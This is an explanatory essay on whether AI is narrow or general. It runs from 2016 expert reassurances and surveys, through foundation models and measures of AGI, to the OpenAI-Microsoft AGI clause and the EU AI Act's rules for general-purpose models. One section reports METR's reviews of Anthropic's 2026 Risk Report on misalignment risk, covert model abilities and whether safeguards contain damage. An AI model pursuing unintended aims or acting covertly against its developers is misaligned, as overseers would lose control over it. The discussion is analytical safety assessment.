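Commercial AI in 2016 was narrow, and Andrew Ng gave a good technical reason why. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he wrote that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, the method behind a CV screener, and that the supply of labelled examples limited what this method could do.

But two sentences later Ng wrote that he was excited about unsupervised learning, which can draw on far more data because it needs no labels. Everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough, he added, and "none of us can predict when there will be one." That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with his comparison to overpopulation on Mars, because a growing colony would give decades of warning as anyone could count the colonists. By Ng's own account, the need for labels kept AI narrow, and his group and others were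 working to remove that obstacle. Language models, which need no labels, removed much of it within a few years.

AI also improved quickly on Etzioni's yardstick, an eighth-grade science exam that he regarded as a somewhat broad test. In 2016, AI programs routinely failed it. In 2019, his institute announced that its program Aristo had scored above 90 percent on the multiple-choice questions of New York State's exam, excluding those with diagrams. Much of the improvement came from language models that other researchers had trained on large amounts of unlabelled text.

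The claim that only general AI could escape control got much less attention, perhaps because it seemed obvious. The researchers tended to describe the danger as films do. Ng spoke of "evil" AI and sentient robots, and the Stanford panel looked for machines with intentions. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell instead argued in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the risk comes from deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. Even without malevolence or consciousness, such a process could cause damage by pursuing a badly specified objective very effectively, and the damage may be impossible to undo.

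Dafoe and Russell argued that a machine could be dangerous even if its only goals were the ones people gave it. This undermined the AI100 panel's reassurance that no machine had intentions of its own. But Dafoe and Russell were talking about machines smarter than people, so they did not show that a narrow system could get out of control. Whether other kinds of serious danger require general AI is a separate question.

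### "More than 25 years"

Even if all three premises were true, "for decades" would not follow from them. They imply that current products are safe and that improving them will not produce general AI, but they leave open when somebody might produce it by another route. The claim also required a forecast, which Etzioni tried to supply.

In March 2016 he put a single question to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society in the field. Using a definition of superintelligence by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, he asked when they thought we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, or 41 percent:

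| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that for 92.5 percent of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". *MIT Technology Review* published his article that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

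Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he did think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He and Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had never asked about threats. Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about them, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machines would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 of the hundred replied, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds, but it does address the question in the headline.

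Dafoe and Russell also observed that Etzioni could just as easily have announced that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That would also have been an overstatement, because people can expect something without thinking it inevitable, but it shows how little we can conclude from the survey's four answer options. More importantly, they objected that a catastrophe more than 25 years away can still be worth preventing. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change and scold anyone who brings them up.

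The survey also gave the fellows no way to express uncertainty. Someone who saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by 2041 would have had to tick "more than 25 years", because a later date was more likely. Suppose all 54 who ticked that box thought so, the six in the row above were certain it would arrive by 2041, and the 20 who said "never" put the chance at zero. The average probability would then be (6 + 54 × ⅓) / 80, or 30 percent. The table would look the same if the 54 had instead thought superintelligence practically impossible before 2100, though a government would presumably want to treat the two situations differently.

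Etzioni's published response was short and friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and welcomed their agreement that claims about AI risk should rest on data. He wrote that "time will tell" about the remaining differences, but did not address the point that his data were about dates.

By then the two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. They disagreed about whether anybody should start work now. Ng said he didn't know how to work on it productively. That is a better argument than saying the danger is far off, because early research on a machine nobody can describe may well be useless. Dafoe and Russell replied that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had clearly stated the problem of specifying a machine's objectives in 1960, and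 that it was still unsolved. Russell later reversed the Mars comparison in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), writing that it was as if we were planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what we would breathe when we got there.

They also cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. But experts have also been badly wrong in the other direction. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. A confident forecast that general AI was centuries away therefore deserved about as much trust as a confident forecast that it was two decades away.

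Brooks expected plenty of time for a different reason. He argued that superintelligent machines would not surprise us, because we would first live with merely annoying and bad-tempered ones and would change course as we went. That is plausible if abilities grow smoothly and people act on the early signs, so his argument gives no reason to ignore them.

### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, offered the best support for the premise that narrow progress does not lead to general AI. He used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that every improvement in a program, however small, is a step along a continuous path to real intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

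In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed four fallacies, the first being that progress in narrow AI is progress towards general AI. She noted that people had hailed Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 in turn as steps towards general AI. According to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the recurring obstacle on this supposed path was the difficulty of giving machines common sense.

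Much of the history supports them, from the General Problem Solver to MYCIN and Deep Blue. Anyone who took Kasparov's defeat in 1997 as evidence that general AI was near made the mistake Dreyfus described.

But Dreyfus showed only that success at one task is not, by itself, evidence of progress towards general intelligence. The public heard a stronger, reassuring claim, that work on narrow tasks would not lead to general intelligence, and his argument does not establish that.

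Translation, which the White House had listed as an example of narrow AI, turned out to be a counterexample to the stronger claim. In 2017, researchers at Google designed the transformer, a new kind of neural network, and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. OpenAI then used the same design to predict the next word in ordinary text. Its 2019 model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 followed a year later with nearly the same design and more than a hundred times as many parameters. It could translate, answer questions and do short sums after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. OpenAI had gained this breadth mostly by making the model larger and training it on more text.

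A defender of Dreyfus can reply that breadth is not generality, and that GPT-3 was no closer to general intelligence than earlier systems. It did make errors of common sense that no child would make. But the reassurance was already doubtful, however general such models really are. It depended on a wide gap between narrow and general AI that work on narrow AI could not reduce, and a tool built for one narrow job, translation, had become the main component of systems that did hundreds. I know of no test available in 2016 that an official could have used to predict that work on translation would lead to such systems and work on chess would not.

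### "Narrow" as a warning

Other researchers called AI narrow to warn people that it needed close watching. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in *Rebooting AI* (2019) that narrow systems work only while the world resembles their training data, and that the immediate danger was in trusting them with decisions anyway.

Amazon's experimental CV screener shows what they had in mind. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had trained it on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers corrected that fault but could not be sure there were no others, and the company dropped the project. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the program to evaluate candidates. A person would have known that captaining a women's chess club is no reason to reject an engineer, but the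 program relied only on patterns in old hiring decisions.

So the claim that today's AI is narrow could support opposite conclusions, depending on which harm the speaker had in mind. The researchers who reassured the public were aware of this. The AI100 panel recommended more research on fairness, privacy and security, and Ng expected AI to displace many workers. But the phrase that spread was "nothing to fear", which was false for anyone whose application a faulty program might reject.

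Both groups suspected that talk of superintelligence took attention needed elsewhere. Ng complained that policymakers were misallocating resources to "a phantom", and Kate Crawford, a researcher on AI's social effects, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that the hand-wringing was a distraction from biased systems already in use. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested a version of this concern in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. The experiments measured public opinion, so they did not test Ng's complaint about how officials allocate resources.

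### From "narrow" to "not capable enough"

By 2026 nobody could plausibly reassure the public by calling the leading models narrow. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in June that AI agents could recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Some of these tasks would take people weeks. The remaining reassurance was that the models, though broad, were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

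METR gave a version of this argument in October 2026. In August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published its *Risk Report* (2026), arguing among other things that its models were unlikely to do catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's case concerned what the models could do covertly, but several others concerned how likely misalignment was and whether safeguards would contain the damage.

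Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to make the models behave well, and they thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

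Like Ng and Etzioni, METR relied mainly on what machines could not do, and much less on how they would behave if they could. The older claim covered all AI for decades and rested on the category of narrow AI, supported by expert opinion and the absence of any general machine. METR's claim is more defensible because it is much smaller, covering only one company's models as they stood in July 2026 and resting on judgements about particular abilities.

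People had not agreed on when the older reassurance would stop applying. In 2020, Etzioni proposed some warning signs, comparing them to canaries in a coal mine. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. This was an improvement because people now knew what would count against his argument. But no government or company had committed to act if these signs appeared, and driverless taxis were soon carrying passengers in several American cities without anyone announcing that the argument no longer held.

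A single new model can make METR's claim out of date. Anthropic's report listed as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, without the gradual warning Brooks was counting on. In November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. The same day METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, that AI would speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

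The reassurance that AI systems are too limited to be dangerous may also stop being true without anyone noticing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators publish their overall conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Anyone could check in 2016 that a Go program was unable to drive a car, but outsiders who want to check whether Anthropic's models are still too limited to be dangerous have to rely largely on the company and the few evaluators it admits.

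## Did foundation models break the distinction?

Under the old distinction, every AI system was either narrow or general, and no general ones existed yet. Both claims were easy to defend until 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 took more than two dozen language tests without separate training for any of them and did well on many. Researchers still disagree about what this means. Some think general AI already exists, some think it doesn't, and others think generality comes in degrees, so there may be no single moment when it arrives.

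### How one model came to do many jobs

A CV screener learns to predict only the labels on past applications. To catch fraudulent log-ins, the company that built the screener would need new data, new labels and a new program. Engineers can sometimes adapt a classifier to a related task, but Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that rebuilding it is usually simpler.

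GPT-3 learned by predicting the next piece of ordinary text, so nobody had to decide beforehand what it was for. Wang and colleagues explain that a model trained this way forms an internal representation of words, which it can use for tasks its developers never trained it on.

The next step was to get the model to do a particular job without retraining it. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI illustrated the method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) with a short prompt. It began with an instruction to translate English into French and gave three examples: "sea otter" with "loutre de mer", "peppermint" with "menthe poivrée", and a plush giraffe with "girafe peluche". The last line gave only the word "cheese". The most likely continuation is "fromage", so a model that is good at predicting text will translate the word. Given three CVs marked "interview" or "reject" and a fourth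 left unmarked, the same model will screen the fourth, though perhaps poorly.

Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning because the model gets only a few examples. It is unusual in that the model's parameters do not change, so the examples have no effect once the prompt is gone.

GPT-3's results were impressive but very uneven. After seeing worked examples, it got every two-digit addition right, 80 percent of three-digit ones and 9 percent of five-digit ones. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, an older Google model given further training on each test, scored 69.0, but the best system of that kind scored 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. In 2020, a company with a single task and plenty of labelled data was usually still better off with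 a specialised model. That advantage has since disappeared for many language tasks, and five-digit sums are trivial for the leading models of late 2026.

If a prompt isn't enough, a company can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. Suppose the company has 10,000 past job applications, each 1,000 word fragments long. One pass through them covers 10 million fragments, a thirty-thousandth of the 300 billion in GPT-3's original training. So little is enough because the model has already learned to process text. Wang and colleagues note that the company can do this without knowing how the developer built the original model, and without the developer knowing what it will be used for. They still count the result as general-purpose AI, even if it is used only to predict who gets hired.

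A recruiter might not notice whether a classifier, a fine-tuned model or a prompted chatbot was ranking the applicants. But the chatbot could also write the rejection letters, translate them and answer the complaints.

### The case that general AI has arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the leading language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. The models could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages, handle images as well as text, and follow instructions for tasks that were new to them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered a system narrow if it did only the tasks its engineers had planned for when they trained it, even if there were several, and they thought language models had gone beyond that.

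They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that many people regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and awkward to program. The comparison shows that a machine can be general and still have serious flaws. But ENIAC was general in an exact mathematical sense. With enough time and memory, it could have carried out any computation a modern computer can. Nobody has a similar proof that a language model could do every kind of intellectual work.

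In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego went further, answering yes in a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Johnson, in an account for the university, reports that they began by rejecting conditions that people don't meet. No individual knows everything or can do every mental task, so AGI shouldn't have to either. People have false memories and biases, so a model's errors don't rule out AGI. A body isn't essential either, they argued, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

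Chen and colleagues then sorted the evidence into three levels of difficulty. The first was basic literacy and conversation, the second was gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third was revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two. As evidence for the first, Johnson cites a 2025 experiment in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time. That experiment is close to the limited Turing test that Oren Etzioni had proposed as a warning sign. By December 2026 AI had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so the third level no longer looks out of reach, at least in that field.

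This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it is less convincing as proof of general ability because it relies on inferring easy skills from hard ones. That inference usually works with people. Someone who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also count the people in a photograph and remember what happened yesterday, so we rarely check. We can't assume that a language model that succeeds at something hard can do the easy things too.

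### The case that it has not

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, measured the effect of this unevenness on 758 staff of Boston Consulting Group. Consultants who used GPT-4 for a set of product-development tasks worked about 25 percent faster and produced better results. But on a business problem designed to be one GPT-4 was likely to get wrong, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than consultants without it. The two assignments looked about equally hard, so the consultants could not easily tell when to trust the model. A model from late 2026 might well solve the second problem, but its users would still have to find its weak spots.

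François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, raised a deeper objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data. He thought intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he designed a set of puzzles, known as ARC, to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, but GPT-3 solved none.

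In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on ARC using a very large amount of computation. Chollet called it a breakthrough but did not think it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he and his colleagues were already preparing a harder test. People who think AGI has arrived see the harder test as moving the goalposts. The complaint has some merit, but a new test that people find easy and machines find hard is still evidence of a difference between them. If such tests became impossible to write, Chollet's side would have to give up its argument.

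Memory is the gap that has received the most attention. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) report that the models they tested had a kind of amnesia and could not retain what they learned in a conversation after it ended. Developers work around this by putting more into the prompt, such as a whole codebase, or by letting the model search documents. ChatGPT has also been able to save notes about its users since 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness and makes a system look more general than it is. They predicted that long prompts would not be enough for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

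That prediction now looks too pessimistic, at least for programming. In June 2026, METR found that AI agents could complete some software projects that would take people weeks, which suggests that notes and long prompts can make up for much of what an agent doesn't remember. An employer who gets a working program has little reason to care whether the agent remembered its earlier work or read its own notes about it.

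It is also unclear whether memory is part of intelligence. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average. Few people would say that he lacked general intelligence, but he could not have taken over an office job and learned its routines. The missing memory would matter a great deal under Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, which requires a machine to be able to replace a person at work. It matters much less to Chen and colleagues, who ask whether a system thinks flexibly across many subjects.

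### Measuring how general a system is

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with a scale. They rated systems on performance and, separately, on whether they were narrow or general. They defined a general system as one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
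|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert | Better than 90 percent of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99 percent of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | The chess engine Stockfish | None |

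On this scale, Deep Blue, from 1997, is three levels above ChatGPT, but only ChatGPT is general. The scale shows that a general system can be mediocre, which the old vocabulary did not capture. Morris and colleagues rated autonomy separately, since a very capable system may still act only when asked.

But the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed grades only performance. It still classes each system as either narrow or general, and it puts ChatGPT at the lowest level of general AI. The scale is also hard to apply when a system's abilities are very uneven. Morris and colleagues rated a general system by how well it does most tasks, but they did not provide a list of tasks. A model that beats nearly everyone at mathematics and struggles with maps could be placed at several levels, depending on what the list contains.

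Hendrycks and 32 co-authors define AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known critics. The group took a list of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. They made each ability worth 10 percent of the total score and tested GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

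| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

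The total is the sum of the ten scores, each of which is a sum of smaller ones. GPT-5 scored 7% for on-the-spot reasoning. It got full marks for deduction (2%), working out what other people know (2%) and planning (1%), half marks for inferring a rule from examples (2% out of 4%), and nothing for adapting to a rule that changes without warning (0% out of 1%). The memory storage tests include questions such as the name of somebody you met yesterday. The memory retrieval tests include a check for made-up answers, such as a question about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

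Adding the scores lets strong mathematics make up for missing memory. But Hendrycks and colleagues also compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. If a system were only as general as its weakest ability, GPT-5 would score 0%. Doubling the weight of memory storage to 20% and shrinking the other nine weights equally would lower its total from 57% to about 51%. The authors concede that other weights would be reasonable and that a total can mislead, so they recommend publishing the ten scores with it.

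*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits this one with fixing its ten areas in advance, so that a developer can't pass by choosing tests that suit its system. But it finds an ambiguity that matters for policy, because the definition leaves out the ability to act independently and doesn't state whether answering well when prompted is enough. It also distinguishes covering ten areas from coping with unfamiliar conditions, which is closer to what Chollet wanted to measure.

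The scores date from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so 57% does not measure current AI. Some of the progress since then could never raise the total. The standard is a well-educated adult, so GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics, and a model that solves problems mathematicians had failed to solve for decades would get the same 10%. A system could therefore do research that almost no human can do and still fall well short of AGI by this definition. The authors accept this, and write that some strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before AGI.

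### Do abilities rise together?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even ones that seem unrelated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this with a single general factor, *g*, that contributes to performance on all of them. Researchers have since looked for a similar factor in language models.

They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, and calculate how strongly the columns correlate. Factor analysis then asks how much of the pattern a single number per model could explain. In the simplest version, model *i*'s standardised score on test *j* is

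score*ᵢⱼ* = λ*ⱼ* *gᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*

where *gᵢ* is the model's general ability, λ*ⱼ* is how closely the test tracks that ability, and *eᵢⱼ* is everything else. The factor explains a share λ*ⱼ*² of the differences between models on that test. If λ is 0.9 on every test, for instance, it explains 81 percent.

David Ilić, in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), applied this method to two public leaderboards, with 1,232 and 88 models. He found a single factor that explained 85 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 percent for *g* in typical studies of people. In 2024, Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models and 12 tests and again found a strong general factor, along with a smaller one for knowledge and reading. They left open whether they were measuring intelligence or only achievement. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), however, analysed 29 models and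 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension, and basic language modelling) fitted their data better than one.

These figures do count against the 2016 picture of AI as a set of separate problems. If developers had to make progress on each task separately, a model's score in arithmetic would be little help in predicting its score in reading. The most likely reason the scores rise together is that developers train bigger models on more text, which improves most abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found that many abilities correlate closely with training compute.

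But a strong common factor does not make any of the models general. The method explains differences between models, so a test that every model fails has no effect on the result. If all 591 models had scored zero on a test of remembering yesterday's conversation, the general factor would have looked just as strong. The leaderboards also contained many slightly altered copies of the same few models, so 1,232 entries provide much less independent evidence than 1,232 people would. All the tests were written, so they could not detect weaknesses in vision or hearing.

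### Which of the old claims survive

Since GPT-3 at the latest, some AI systems have been neither narrow nor general. GPT-3 did far too many things to be narrow in the White House's sense, but it was far too weak to match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Almost every widely used chatbot since then has also been somewhere in between.

Whether general AI exists now depends on how it is defined. ChatGPT is general AI under a literal reading of the Congressional Research Service's 2017 wording, but not under the European expert group's. Chen and colleagues think the leading models of early 2026 qualify, while GPT-5 was a little over halfway to general AI by the Hendrycks definition. Officials now have to choose a definition, and EU law has adopted its own legal test.

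Other parts of the old distinction are still sound. Many systems in use are still narrow: a classifier trained on hiring decisions can't catch fraud, and Stockfish can't read a CV. A system that can do many tasks also still falls far short of one that matches people at all of them. Bundy's warning that people would infer too much from a Go program's skill applies to chatbots too, though less obviously. People who use a chatbot for an hour will see that it can do more than one thing, and may well assume that it can do the next thing they ask.

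The narrow label is also still useful in practice because it indicates what to test. An engineer can check a CV classifier against past applications it was not trained on and count the errors. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, so evaluators use broad tests of reasoning or language instead. An olympiad medal, for example, reveals very little about whether a model treats job applicants fairly, and Wang and colleagues warn that scores on broad tests are often a poor guide to how a model will do on a particular real job.

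### When money depended on the definition

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a commercial reason to decide what AGI is. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it obtained commercial rights to OpenAI's technology that would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this at the time, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. They were treating general AI as an empty category, although they had agreed to give up a valuable licence if OpenAI built a system that belonged in it.

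The charter's definition was too vague for a contract. Someone would have had to decide which work is economically valuable, how much of it counts as "most", and whether a system that needs frequent help is highly autonomous. OpenAI had a financial interest in a loose reading of the definition, and Microsoft in a strict one.

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft added a financial test to their definition of AGI. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which cites The Information, a system also had to be capable of earning the maximum returns due to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion. This test is measurable, but it has little to do with generality. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Conversely, a machine that could do any job a person can might never earn anything if its developer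 gave it away.

The next version of the agreement, announced in October 2025, returned the decision to human judgement by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Less depended on the decision by then, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. But if the panel had confirmed AGI in 2027, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights, as well as access to OpenAI's confidential research methods three years early. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticised the companies for not naming the panel's members or publishing its criteria.

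The panel arrangement lasted six months. Microsoft (2026) published new terms on 27 April 2026, under which its licence is no longer exclusive but still runs through 2032. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so neither company has to prove how intelligent a machine is to settle when the payments end. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone. As recently as February, the two companies had said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged.

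## Why did the EU write one set of rules for uses and another for general-purpose models?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. Under the proposal, a program that screens job applicants would be regulated because of the decisions it is used to make, regardless of how it works. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept those rules and added a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which gives developers duties regardless of how customers use the models. Lawmakers added the chapter because rules about specific uses were hard to apply to a product with no particular use. Only the developer knows what went into a model and can test it before thousands of other companies build on it.

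### Intended purpose

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, a concept from EU product law. A product's intended purpose is the use its manufacturer states in the label, instructions and advertising, and it determines which safety rules the manufacturer must follow. In 2012, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a device that recorded electrical activity in the brain. A competitor argued that the seller, BioSemi, had to certify it as a medical device. BioSemi had not offered it for medical use, and the court held that an instrument for measuring the human body is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends a medical purpose.

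This is a practical way to regulate product safety, because a manufacturer usually knows what it made a product for, and officials don't have to imagine everything a buyer might do with it. A company can't easily evade the rules with a disclaimer in the manual, because its sales material counts too.

The Commission used the concept to sort AI into four groups. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and to set strict duties for high-risk uses, including hiring, education and border control. People had to be told when they were dealing with a chatbot, and the Commission left nearly everything else alone. It expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to count as high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis written just after negotiators agreed on the final rules.

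*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) argues that the Commission had the AI scandals of the late 2010s in mind. Its main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. COMPAS calculated a risk score from facts an official entered, such as the defendant's age and number of earlier arrests, and it produced more false alarms for Black defendants than for white ones. It was a statistical formula with one use, so a regulator who knew that use knew most of what could go wrong. But GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the Act, had no intended purpose.

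### One chatbot, three jobs

Suppose three companies sell the same chatbot, built on the same model with the same parameters, and each advertises it for a different job. Under the Act as it now stands, they have very different duties:

| Advertised purpose | Category | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | Not high-risk | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI |
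| Screening job applicants | High-risk, because the Act lists recruitment as a sensitive use | Manage risks, check the data, keep records and allow for human oversight |
| Suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor | High-risk, because the chatbot is also a medical device that an outside body must certify | The same as for hiring, plus the requirements of medical device law |

The differences make sense, since a clumsy letter does less harm than a missed tumour. But a recruiter could buy the letter-writing version, paste in forty CVs and ask for the best five. The applicants would then face the same risk as if the recruiter had bought the CV-screening version, even though the provider never offered the letter-writing version for hiring.

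The 2021 proposal handled that case badly, because a customer who changed a system's purpose took on the provider's duties only if the system was already high-risk, and a letter-writing chatbot was not. The final Act treats anyone who changes a general-purpose system's purpose to a high-risk one as its provider. It is less clear whether using the chatbot on forty CVs for a single afternoon counts as changing its purpose.

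Even a conscientious recruiter could not meet the provider's obligations alone. The provider of a high-risk system has to document how it works and examine the data behind it, but here only the model's developer has that information. In 2021 the Commission had assumed that companies would get what they needed from their suppliers, and it asked suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate "as appropriate". That was reasonable when a company ordered a small custom classifier, but much less so when a start-up rented access to GPT-3 from OpenAI and had no power to demand anything.

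### How lawmakers repaired the proposal

The first warnings came within months. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and other groups told a public consultation in August 2021 that the draft did not address general-purpose AI, which was not limited to any one of the high-risk uses it listed.

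The next moves came from the Council, where member states' governments negotiate under a presidency that rotates every six months. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency added an article providing that selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the Act. Responsibility would begin with whoever put the system to a regulated use. Risto Uuk calls the article the earliest hint that general-purpose systems might need their own treatment, while *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes it as an explicit exclusion, and both descriptions are accurate.

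France, which held the presidency next, proposed nearly the opposite. Its 2022 draft added a title on general-purpose systems and extended some of the high-risk duties to their providers where customers might use the systems in high-risk settings.

The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency. It kept the French idea but left the Commission to decide later exactly how the duties would apply. A provider could avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in good faith. The developer of the letter-writing chatbot could have done so with one sentence in its terms of use.

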